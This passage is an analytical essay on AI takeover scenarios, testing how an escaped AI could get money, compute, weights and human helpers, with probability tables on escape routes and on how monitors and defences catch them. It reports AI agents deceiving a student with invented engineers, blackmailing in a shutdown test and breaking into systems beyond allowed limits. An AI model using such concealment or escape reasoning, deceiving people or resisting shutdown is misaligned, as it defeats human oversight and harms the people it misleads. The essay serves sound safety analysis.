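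The AI then has to check the contractors' work. If each contractor has a 90% chance of doing the job properly, the chance that all ten jobs are right is only 35%. The AI could have a second person inspect each job, and hire a replacement contractor if the work is bad. That makes success much more likely, but it doubles the number of people who have seen something. The table is based on the assumptions that inspectors always spot bad work, that replacements are as reliable as the original contractors, and that each person involved has a 2% chance of saying something that leads to discovery.

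| | No inspections | Every job inspected |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 10 | About 21 |
| All ten jobs are right | 35% | 90% |
| Somebody gives the room away | 18% | 35% |
| The room is ready and still secret | 28% | 59% |

With these invented figures, the inspections are worth the risk. The AI could also check some of the work itself, by connecting to a computer to see whether it runs. For other jobs it could ask for photographs, as customers did in 37% of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined. A photograph can show that a box has arrived, but it is much less help in judging whether an electrician's work is safe.

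Contractors who don't know they are working for an AI can't reveal it. They may still tell a friend about an odd customer who never answers the phone, or complain to the landlord about a late payment. The AI could pay them to keep quiet, but then they would know the customer was hiding something.

Dividing the work also doesn't hide the address, which most of the contractors have to know. The AI can get the room built by ten people who know almost nothing, but at least one of them has to stay involved, possibly for years, because the landlord will contact whoever signed the lease about unpaid rent, a leaking roof or an unexpectedly large electricity bill.

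### The student and the two fake engineers

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get help from a stranger without paying anything. AISI was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran 122 attempts with seven models, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

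In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source program. It needed the maintainer's approval, so it researched the people who ran the project and invented identities to win them over.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, told Reuters he noticed the code while looking for projects that would improve his CV. He posted a public warning, according to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, and the account that had submitted the code replied that it was harmless. A second account then agreed, under the name of Lena Brandt, a supposed engineer in Germany whom the agent had also made up. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, but he checked the code again with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The program's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

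The agent acted much more on its own initiative than GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit. AISI set the goal, but nobody told the agent to deceive anyone or involve outsiders. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report, in which Mythos 5 "decided" to try this kind of attack. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task by permitted means. That doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

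AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic said in a statement that the conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any of its production models (quoted in Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare, *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*).

The case supports the stories in one respect, since the agent needed only free accounts to invent two engineers and start a conversation between them. It also shows a weakness of deception, since one student who read the code could prevent the single approval the agent wanted. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

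### One good conversation

Demir could test what the agent told him by reading the code, but most people who talk to a persuasive stranger have nothing similar to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on people in that position, run at AISI and Oxford with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The AIs changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

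The AIs won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

The fourth experiment is closer to recruitment, because it involved money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A ten-minute conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. At that rate, an AI would need about 4,700 conversations, or 780 hours of chat, to raise £1,000, though it could hold many of them at once. But these people were being paid to take part, had only just received the money and were giving it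 to a well-known charity. An AI raising money for itself would have to lie about the cause or find someone willing to give money to an AI.

The researchers had told the AIs to persuade people and had chosen the approach, so the AIs weren't acting on their own initiative. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People who had talked to Claude about the charity four and a half months earlier were no longer detectably more generous with a new £1.

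A single conversation can evidently get someone to do a small thing today, but it doesn't seem to create a lasting supporter. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would, and an AI that wanted a loyal helper would presumably keep talking to that person.

### Threats and promises

Blackmail can produce quick obedience, but the AI must first know something damaging. Anthropic supplied the secret in a 2025 experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*. Models could read a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Nobody had suggested blackmail, although the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options. The model was also trying to stop the executive from acting, which is easier than making someone work.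 A blackmailed helper has good reason to do the job badly and to look for a way to get rid of the blackmailer.

An AI needs neither money nor a secret to promise a helper better treatment. But the helper must believe that the AI will probably win, and that it will reward them afterwards, when it no longer needs them. An AI that has just escaped and is looking for its first server will find it especially hard to show that it will probably win, and by the time it is powerful enough to be convincing, it needs the helper less.

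Making the promise is also dangerous, because the AI has to reveal what it is. Suppose one person in 20 would accept and one in ten of those who refuse would report the offer. The AI would then have about a 66% chance of being reported before it found its first ally. A job advertisement carries much less risk, since people who ignore it don't learn that an AI placed it. The AI could improve its chances by getting to know people first and making the offer only to those who seemed sympathetic. Karnofsky doesn't discuss how the AI would choose whom to ask.

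### People who believe in a chatbot

Some people sympathize with AIs. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was a person. He told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, and that he had then invited one to his home to talk to it. Google suspended him and later fired him.

LaMDA was much weaker than the models of 2026, yet Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer with access to the company's systems, knowingly helped it. Lemoine said the chatbot itself asked for a lawyer, but he had spent months asking it about its feelings and rights, and a chatbot can easily continue a conversation in the direction its user has chosen. His devotion also made him useless for secret work, because he believed LaMDA was a person being mistreated and went to the newspapers about it.

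Many more cases appeared in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post from that September, Adele Lopez described users who had come to see a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, as a conscious being with a name and a mission. They set up websites and online communities for these personas, campaigned for AI rights and published prompts that others could use to bring out a similar persona in their own chatbots. The chatbots had often written these texts, and the users posted them online.

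It is hard to say whether the users or the models took the initiative. As far as anyone knows, no developer or researcher had told the models to recruit people. But Lopez found that many of the users were already interested in mysticism, and the models tended to go along with what users wanted. A persona can spread because people like it, without any plan to spread. Lopez also relied heavily on public posts, so we can't tell from her examples how common such users are or whether any of them would keep a secret.

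Attachment to GPT-4o was much wider than this. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. If one in 10,000 of them had been willing to rent a server for GPT-4o, it would have had dozens of helpers.

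They could not have done much with the server, because OpenAI never released the model's weights. An AI that had copied its own weights would still have to find its admirers, who would be talking to the version on the company's website, and convince them that it was the same AI. If the version on the website tried to recruit them instead, the company could read the conversations.

### A caretaker for the headquarters

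Karnofsky's scenario requires helpers who will stay for a long time. His AIs want an "AI headquarters" where they can run safe from shutdown, make money and eventually build robots and weapons. He argues that the authorities would find the headquarters hard to detect because it would officially belong to humans. This argument about concealment is sound, but it depends on the owners continuing to cooperate. Karnofsky offers only his list of motives as a reason they would, and gives no precedent for people keeping up such an arrangement.

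The early stage of an AI takeover story has a fairly good real-world parallel. From 2020 to 2023, Christina Chapman kept laptops running in her Arizona home so that North Korean computer workers could pretend to be in the United States. She got involved after someone asked her on LinkedIn to be the American face of a business. According to American prosecutors, the scheme brought in more than $17 million from over 300 companies. The FBI found more than 90 laptops when it searched her home, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

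Chapman's clients kept her help for three years by paying her, which suggests that an AI could get someone to look after its servers without winning anyone's loyalty. She continued even though she knew she was helping people use false identities. But her clients were earning wages from the start, so an AI copying them would again need money first.

A case like this gives much less support to the later stage. Someone running a room full of laptops can tell themselves that the business is slightly dishonest. A factory that makes military robots for an unknown owner would have more staff, and they would understand more of what they were doing and face far worse punishment. Karnofsky gives these workers the same reasons to stay as he gives the first person who rents a server.

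## Does offering several routes make the first step more credible?

Karnofsky lists several reasons why people might help an AI and doesn't choose between them. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same for most of the first step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, has four possible ways to steal its own weights and five to get chips. Each time, they write that one of the plans works and that it doesn't matter which, so a reader who finds one route silly can pick another.

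### How Sable gets its first chips

An AI company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Sable has no internet connection. During the run, it begins to think in ways that Galvanic's safety training doesn't cover, and it realises that it could get more of what it wants outside the company's control. It expects Galvanic to reinforce whatever thinking led to correct answers, so it mixes its plans into that thinking. The engineers are pleased with the results and reinforce the plans along with the mathematics. A few days later, Galvanic gives the new model to hundreds of large companies.

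Copies of Sable at these companies begin to work together. Many have an internet connection and little supervision. By the following Sunday, they have stolen the weights, a file of about eight terabytes, and started a hidden copy on 2,000 GPUs to coordinate the others.

| What Sable needs | Possible routes | What Yudkowsky and Soares offer in support |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Corporate spies, a break-in from outside, or data hidden in an employee's video files or other network traffic | Sable's training in hacking |
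| Chips, or money to rent them | Theft from cryptocurrency exchanges or banks, blackmail, remote work under a false identity, or secret use of a startup's GPUs | Real thefts, and a claim that the startup wouldn't notice |
| More money | Stolen passwords, scams and programmers' salaries | The spread of AI scams and realistic AI video |
| Helpers | Lonely users, online groups that follow an AI's advice, criminals and a man with a barn | Existing groups of this kind, and an AI that became popular on X |

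Sable gets most of its helpers after the hidden copy is running. Its copies break into Galvanic and replace the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that the company then releases to the public. Sable can now talk to almost anyone. It befriends lonely people and looks for someone who will open a social media account and let it post. It also takes jobs as a remote programmer, some at companies that already use Sable under its own name.

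The man with the barn lives alone in North Dakota and doesn't ask many questions. Sable arranges for him to get rich by gambling, and in return he houses half a dozen robots that Sable has no particular plan for yet. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how he wins.

Other parts of the story are better supported. According to a footnote, every event given a date in the story really happened, so readers can look up the theft of $1.46 billion from the Bybit exchange in 2025. Truth Terminal, an AI on X, also existed and attracted hundreds of thousands of followers. But a person had allowed it to post, so it is a precedent for an AI with a human front, not for one acting alone.

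Sable also needs much less money than Clippy. Air and colleagues give a price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100, so 2,000 of them would cost between $840,000 and $1.3 million a week. A year would cost $44 million to $70 million, roughly what Clippy spends in an hour. An eight-terabyte model fits on 100 H100s, so Sable would have room for 20 copies.

### What extra routes are worth

A story with five steps that each have an 80% chance of working has a 33% chance of working overall. Giving each step several routes can raise that chance, even if no single route is very likely to work.

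Suppose each of five steps has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working. A step fails only when all three routes fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 87.5% of the time, and all five succeed about 51% of the time.

This is the strongest argument for telling the story the way Yudkowsky and Soares do. There are now 15 routes, so proving one impossible lowers the overall chance only from 51% to 44%. To refute the story, a critic has to show that a whole step fails, which is much harder.

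In one small real example, Mythos 5 was trying to get an email address and couldn't pay for a phone number, but it found a free email service that didn't require one. A prediction that the model would fail because it couldn't raise money would have been wrong.

But the 51% figure assumes that the routes are independent. Suppose instead that all three routes at each step face the same defence, which the AI has a 50% chance of beating. If the defence holds, it blocks all three, so three routes are no better than one. Each step then succeeds half the time, and all five succeed only about 3% of the time.

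Failed attempts may also put the whole plan at risk. Suppose the routes are independent and the AI tries them one at a time, but each failure has a 20% chance of alerting someone who stops the plan. The chance of completing a step then falls to 78%.

| Routes at each step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| One route with an 80% chance | 80% | 33% |
| Three independent routes with a 50% chance each | 87.5% | 51% |
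| The same three, if a failure can end the plan | 78% | 29% |
| Three routes that one defence can block, with a 50% chance of beating it | 50% | 3% |

Most real cases would fall somewhere between independent routes and routes that all face the same defence. If each of the five steps had a 20% chance that one defence would block every route, an AI would have at most a 33% chance of completing all five, however many routes it had.

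### Which of Sable's routes are independent?

The routes to the weights are less varied than they look. They all involve sending eight terabytes out through Galvanic's network, except perhaps for the spies, who might carry the file out by hand. A strict limit on how much data can leave the computers that store the weights would make all the network routes harder.

Sable also has only six days, so it must move about 1.3 terabytes a day. If an employee normally transferred 100 gigabytes of video a day and Sable added 10% to that, the theft would take 800 days. Hiding the weights in other traffic could also be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares could give Sable more time without changing much else, but then Sable would have to stay unnoticed for longer. With the deadline they chose, the spies and the direct break-in are the most believable routes.

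The ways of getting chips overlap even more, because theft, blackmail and honest work all produce money, and Sable still has to find a company that will rent it 2,000 GPUs. If cloud companies checked new customers carefully, they could turn Sable away wherever the money came from. Blackmail could get around this if the victim already had a large cloud account. Honest work is unlikely to help by Sunday, because few employers pay a new programmer within a week.

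Using a startup's chips avoids the problem of opening an account. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a startup renting 10,000 GPUs probably wouldn't notice its AI training 10% too slowly, because nobody knows how fast an AI ought to train. That may be true of a new project, but if Sable arrived halfway through, the engineers could compare the speed with the previous week's. A tenth of 10,000 GPUs is also only 1,000, half of what Sable gets.

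Sable's five ways of getting chips are therefore closer to two, renting them and diverting them. If each of these two independently had a 50% chance of working, Sable would have a 75% chance of getting its chips, compared with 97% for five independent routes with the same odds.

Sable's ways of finding helpers depend less on one another. A lonely user, a criminal and a man who wants to get rich have different reasons to cooperate, and no single check would stop them all. But many of them meet Sable through Galvanic's own service. If the company discovered what Sable-mini was doing, it could shut the service down and cut Sable off from many of its helpers at once.

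OpenAI's rebuilt package service was a shared defence that could in principle have stopped all the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they soon got through it.

### Is the plot contrived?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, admires the book but dislikes this story. Sable becomes dangerous because of a new technique called parallel scaling, which makes it more capable the more machines it runs on. Alexander feels this is a "deus ex machina" that lets one AI suddenly leap ahead. He thinks each dramatic twist after that gives readers another chance to decide the story sounds crazy.

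He accepts that an AI could steal money but thinks it wouldn't need to, because companies would willingly hand more and more of the economy to a useful AI. Adding more ways to steal wouldn't satisfy him, since he wants a story in which the AI doesn't have to.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the plot complicated on purpose. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, says that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, explains that they made the company fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. This helps explain why the obstacles can feel staged, but it also makes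 the first half of the story a better argument, because Sable has to get past real precautions.

Sable has a much easier time after Galvanic releases it. Many of its schemes fail, but none of the failures leads anyone to it. Jakub Kraus finds this hard to accept. His *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) points out that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also a place where people could have built a better defence, such as by protecting Galvanic's weights better or using cheap AI models to watch for signs of malice. He also thinks it is unrealistic that nobody suspects an AI. In the book, intelligence agencies sometimes detect Sable's break-ins but blame foreign hackers.

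The break-ins of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents within ten days, but Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three cases. Sable could plausibly hide one theft for a few weeks, but hiding dozens of schemes for five months would be harder, especially once investigators had learned to suspect AI agents.

AI in Context, the video channel of the charity 80,000 Hours, removed some of the features that bothered Alexander when it retold the story. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two main reasons: the video had only 40 minutes to tell the story and explain the book's arguments, and its makers wanted Sable to resemble existing AIs.

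In the book, Sable reasons in long lists of numbers and shares memories across 200,000 GPUs. In the video, it reasons in words, many copies of it run separately, and it changes its own weights directly instead of manipulating how Galvanic trains it. AI in Context says it wants to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and that it isn't criticising the book's realism.

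Most of these changes affect how Sable thinks, such as whether it thinks in English, so they make little difference to the case for its money-making routes, such as stealing bitcoin. AI in Context also changed Sable's use of Sable-mini for simplicity. That change matters more for the first step, because the book's Sable reaches the public and finds many of its helpers through Sable-mini.

### Could evidence count against the list?

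Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. Their main objection is to the theory of what AIs want in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that if an AI behaves badly, that supports the theory, and if it behaves well, it might be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with a murder plot, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence for it.

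They don't discuss how Sable gets its chips, but a list of routes can have a similar problem. If a test shows that an AI can't get money by one method, a believer can say it would have used another. If the AI fails at all of them, the believer can still say a smarter one might have succeeded.

Researchers can answer the first reply by writing down the list of routes before they start testing. Suppose a reader thinks an AI is equally likely to succeed with half of the routes or with only 5% of them. If the AI then failed at five independent routes in a row, the probability that it would succeed with half would fall from 50% to about 4%. Tests like AISI's RepliBench already measure some of the necessary skills, so researchers can gather evidence on this part of the story.

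The second reply is harder to answer, because researchers can't test an AI that doesn't exist yet. One commenter on the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones would prove little. That is a fair point about hidden motives, but it is less persuasive about money and computers, because models in 2026 were already breaking into companies and trying to pay for things.

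Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also expect many stages between a powerless AI and one that nobody can stop. During those stages, AIs would try some of Sable's routes and get caught, and people could improve their defences. Sable's story leaves out these stages. Galvanic's earlier models fell for its traps until the company trained them not to, but none escaped and gave the world a warning.

### Losing to a chess engine

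Yudkowsky and Soares reply to doubts about the details by comparing superintelligence to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them but could easily predict that it would win. They end the story in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the same comparison, describing the human player's defeat as an "easy call", according to SuperSummary's study guide.

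In an ordinary chess game, the engine starts with a full set of pieces, but a program that owns nothing has no equivalent resources. A fairer comparison would be an odds game, in which the engine starts with fewer pieces.

Chess engines have become very good at winning games they start with fewer pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* recounts that in November 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down. But Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a report from the same year in which another grandmaster, David Smerdon, beat Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight, even though the engine was far stronger than either man.

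Five years later, starting without a knight was no longer a big enough handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that versions of the Leela engine were beating grandmasters by wide margins in fairly fast games despite starting without a rook, which is worth more than a knight. In even faster games, a person had to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela when it started without its queen.

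These results support Yudkowsky and Soares more than a sceptic might expect. People would probably have underestimated how large a disadvantage skill could overcome. But the engine's developers had trained these versions to play with missing pieces, and the versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. Sable, by contrast, has practised hacking but never escaping from a company and hiding from the world.

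Skill can also make up for only so much missing material. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 points on the Elo scale. A queen is worth nine points of material, or about 630 Elo. Stockfish's rating is about 800 Elo above the highest any human has reached, so on these rough figures, losing a queen would remove more than three-quarters of its lead. With only its king and pawns, it would give up about 2,200 Elo. With only its king, it couldn't win at all, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

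The chess comparison suits Sable fairly well because Sable starts with much more than a king. Before it steals anything, Galvanic and its customers have given it thousands of working copies of itself, internet connections, and access to the networks of hundreds of large companies. The comparison would be much less convincing for an AI on a sealed computer.

Chess players can also be confident about Stockfish because they have watched it win a huge number of games. Nobody has a similar record for AIs that try to escape and set themselves up independently. The few documented partial attempts had mixed results, and the models were not trying to take over the world.

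Even if the comparison is right about superintelligence, Sable isn't superintelligent when it gets its first chips. Yudkowsky and Soares say that months later it is still perhaps comparable to a moderately brilliant person with an enormous amount of time to think. It becomes a superintelligence about three years after Galvanic creates it. Their easy call is about the outcome of a contest with that later Sable, so it doesn't show whether the earlier one would get its 2,000 GPUs by Sunday.

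## What does each story assume already exists?

In Karnofsky's story, human allies can rent servers for an AI only because companies already rent servers to strangers. Takeover stories tend to mention such services only briefly, because readers use them too and hardly notice them.

In some older novels, the machine depends on telephones. The computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) already runs a lunar colony's telephones and keeps many of its accounts, so it can give human rebels private lines and money. The novel isn't quite a takeover story, since the computer sides with the rebels. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student's program spreads from one mainframe to another over telephone links. In Daniel Suarez's later novel *Daemon* (2006), a dead games designer's program recruits followers through online games.

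| Condition | Roughly when it appeared | Story | What the AI uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone exchanges and computerised accounts | By 1960 | *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Private conversations and money |
| Mainframes with telephone links | 1960s | *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Other people's computers |
| Electronic banking between countries | 1970s | Turry (2015), Sable (2025) | A possible source of money |
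| A searchable internet | Mid-1990s | Mail-order DNA (2006) | Finding laboratories and a helper |
| Online games with many thousands of players | Late 1990s | *Daemon* (2006) | Followers |
| Companies that make whole genes to order and send them by courier | About 2000 | Mail-order DNA, Turry | The first molecular machines |
| Cloud servers | 2006 | Turry, Karnofsky's AIs (2022) | Backup copies and rented hardware |
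| Cryptocurrency | 2009 | Clippy (2022), Sable | Money to steal |
| Cloud GPUs | 2010 | Clippy, Sable | Compute |
| Routine business by video call | 2020 | Clippy | Passing as a human customer |
| Companies that run AI agents | 2025 | Sable | Thousands of working copies inside other firms |

Yudkowsky, Urban, Gwern, and Yudkowsky and Soares all gave their AI at least one service that was less than ten years old at the time of writing. The gene companies had existed for about six years when Yudkowsky wrote his story, and business by video call had been routine for only two years when Gwern wrote his. Some of these services matter less than others. Urban's AI, Turry, could have kept its backup copies on hijacked servers without the cloud.

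### The DNA story in 1986

A reader can find out which services a story requires by keeping the AI as described, moving everything else back twenty years, and looking for the first step that fails. For the draft by Yudkowsky (2006), the new setting would be 1986.

The AI begins by solving protein folding. If it can do this from physics alone, the year makes no difference. If it needs examples to learn from, it would struggle in 1986, when the public archive of protein structures held fewer than 500, compared with about 40,000 in 2006.

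Even if it succeeds, the next step, emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory, is the first that clearly fails. A few companies sold synthetic DNA in 1986, but only in short pieces, and customers ordered by post or telephone. A gene of 1,000 letters would take about 50 pieces of 40 letters each, 25 for each of DNA's two strands. Fifty such genes would take about 2,500 pieces, and a skilled person would have to join them in the right order.

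The AI would therefore need a molecular biologist before it could order anything useful. Finding one would also be harder. At the end of 1986, the internet connected about 5,000 computers, nearly all at universities, research laboratories, military sites and technology companies. An internet user then was more likely than one today to work near a laboratory, but the AI had no search engine to find that person, and an email address usually showed the sender's institution. Only the courier part of the plan would work as written, because FedEx had been flying parcels overnight since 1973.

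In 2006, the AI could have bought the biologist's work without explaining itself to anyone, though at a dollar or more per letter the fifty genes would have cost at least $50,000. Chemists had made gene-building routine, network engineers had connected the laboratories, and the laboratories accepted orders from strangers. People had already built most of the first half of the AI's fast route to nanotechnology for one another's use, although Yudkowsky credits the route to the AI's intelligence.

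A superintelligence in 1986 might have found some other way, as he could reply, but that would be a different story with its own conditions to check. People can also take away a service that a story relies on. In 2026 the AI could download a protein-folding program, but many DNA providers would want to know who was ordering.

### Clippy in 2002

Gwern published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022 and set it in an unspecified later year, so the test moves Clippy to 2002. Nobody could have trained HQU then, but the test assumes Clippy already has its abilities.

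| Step | In 2002 | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a badly coded website | Such websites were common | Yes |
| Copy 50 terabytes of weights to the machine behind it | A large hard drive held about 200 gigabytes, so Clippy would need 250 of them | No |
| Steal several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency | Bitcoin was seven years away | No |
| Rent compute by the hour | Amazon's cloud was four years away | No |
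| Fool a sales representative | A telephone call would do, so Clippy wouldn't need a face | Yes, and more easily |
| Take over a billion devices | The world had fewer than a billion PCs in use | No |

Clippy fails on its first night, before it needs any money. It would need more than eight years to copy itself over a 1.5-megabit line, a common business connection at the time. Even a version 1% of the size would take a month.

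Even if Clippy could escape in 2002, it would have nothing suitable to steal. The nearest equivalent to cryptocurrency then was e-gold, a private digital currency that let people open accounts without proving who they were. In 2006, when e-gold was close to its peak, the gold behind it was worth about $71 million. Clippy spends that much in less than an hour and a half. Setting the story in 2012 doesn't solve the problem, because all the bitcoin in existence at the end of that year was worth about $140 million.

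The most striking gap is in compute. The world's fastest supercomputer in 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, performed about 36 trillion operations a second. A single H100 GPU is rated to do more of the same kind of arithmetic per second, and in 2026 anyone could rent one for a few dollars an hour.

Computers were much less secure in 2002, so an AI that needed only a few thousand weak ones might have had an easier time then than now. In July 2001, a fairly simple program called Code Red spread to about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. But Gwern's AI, Clippy, needs size and speed, which come almost entirely from an industry that grew up after 2006 to sell computing at short notice.

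### What the stories assume about people

Dates are easy to check. The authors also make assumptions about how people behave, and these are less visible because nobody launches them as a product:

- Strangers will do business without meeting.
- Nobody compares records from different places.
- Defenders react slowly.
- No other capable AI is watching.

The assumption about strangers still holds for small purchases. By 2026 an agent could post a job on a website built for that purpose and get dozens of applicants. The assumption has become less reliable for larger transactions since Yudkowsky wrote, because banks, exchanges and DNA providers ask more questions. Mona, the AI that managed a café in Stockholm, lost suppliers because it had no BankID.

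Gwern's story relies heavily on nobody comparing records. HQU's escape leaves an oddly long training episode with no reward at the end, which he says would have surprised an auditor if there had been one. In the story, an international agreement called the Taipei Entente requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. The researcher stays below the limit because a bigger run would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

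Clippy's rented chips far exceed that limit. If $50 million an hour paid for 12.5 million H100s, each doing 10^15 operations a second, Clippy would pass it in about six minutes. But each cloud company sees only its own new customers, and nobody adds up the total. Nobody connects the break-ins, the cloud bills and the hijacked devices until Wednesday, five days after the first theft. On Wait But Why, Urban makes a similar assumption in half a sentence, when Turry diverts electricity to its projects in a way it knows nobody will detect.

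The break-ins of 2026 suggest that this assumption is realistic for a while, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of what their agents were doing for weeks or months before they understood them. Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs, which would take a person nearly 12 working years at ten minutes each. That helps explain why nobody had read them all. AI models can do much of that reading in days, so by 2026 companies had less excuse for leaving records unread, though someone still had to decide to check them.

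How quickly defenders respond depends on what they are defending. Stablecoin issuers began freezing the money stolen from Binance within an hour. In Gwern's story, traders and developers take longer but still get to the flaw by Saturday. Companies have been much slower to find intruders on their computers than to notice missing money. An AI in 2026 would therefore have a better chance of hiding on somebody's server for a month than of keeping $300 million for a day.

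Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. On Cold Takes, he compares an AI takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. The comparison fits a large population of AIs better than a single escaped program, which has nobody to act with and must survive its first month alone.

### Who else is watching?

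Yudkowsky and Urban each describe a world with one AI that matters. Gwern adds a second, LevAIthan, which belongs to a national laboratory and is far larger than HQU. Its builders have divided it into many weaker models that can exchange only human-readable messages, which people regularly check. On Monday it notices strange patterns in markets and on social media, and many hours later it tells its managers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority, so they run it again and start checking its work. Clippy uses hijacked drones to destroy LevAIthan before they finish.

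Gwern says the people inside LevAIthan make it both safe and slow. A company that used AI for defence in 2026 faced the same trade-off. It could let the AI cut off a suspicious customer immediately and accept some mistakes, or wait for an employee to agree and give an intruder more time.

By 2026 the assumption that no other capable AI was watching had become false. The student who spotted Mythos 5's harmful code checked it with another Claude model. In tests of customer screening for DNA orders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about 90% of the checks on its work, compared with about 80% for human screeners. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18. A defender also has advantages an escaped AI lacks, such as a budget and legal access to its own records.

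A monitoring AI is useful only if it is running and on the defender's side. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Karnofsky discusses the hope that many companies and governments with their own AIs would create a balance of power. He replies that this fails if the AIs share goals opposed to humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans.

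His reply depends on that "if". The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated when they were supposed to work alone, but they were copies of related models with the same task. When different models ran competing vending machines, they agreed on prices, but one soon broke the agreement. AIs from rival companies might join forces against humans, or one might report the other to gain an advantage. This question doesn't arise in most takeover stories because they have only one AI.

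### An AI that doesn't need to escape

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a takeover that succeeds despite several monitoring AIs and a capable rival. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues intended it as a forecast, so they give dates and quantities for almost everything.

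In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. It could break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, although the team doesn't know how well it would do as the weeks went by. This is the first step that most takeover stories are about, and Agent-2 never takes it. (Chinese spies steal its weights the following month. A monitoring AI notices the transfer and alerts the company, but the thieves still get away with the file.)

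By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Its training has left it with aims that differ from the company's, and it is willing to deceive people to pursue them. But it doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because as long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5.

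| Resource | How Clippy gets it | Who supplies it in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Steals cryptocurrency | OpenBrain, then investors who put trillions of dollars into new factories |
| Compute | Rents and hijacks machines | OpenBrain, whose computers have cost $200 billion by late 2026 |
| Helpers | Uses fake identities and human fronts | OpenBrain's staff, government officials and well-paid factory workers |
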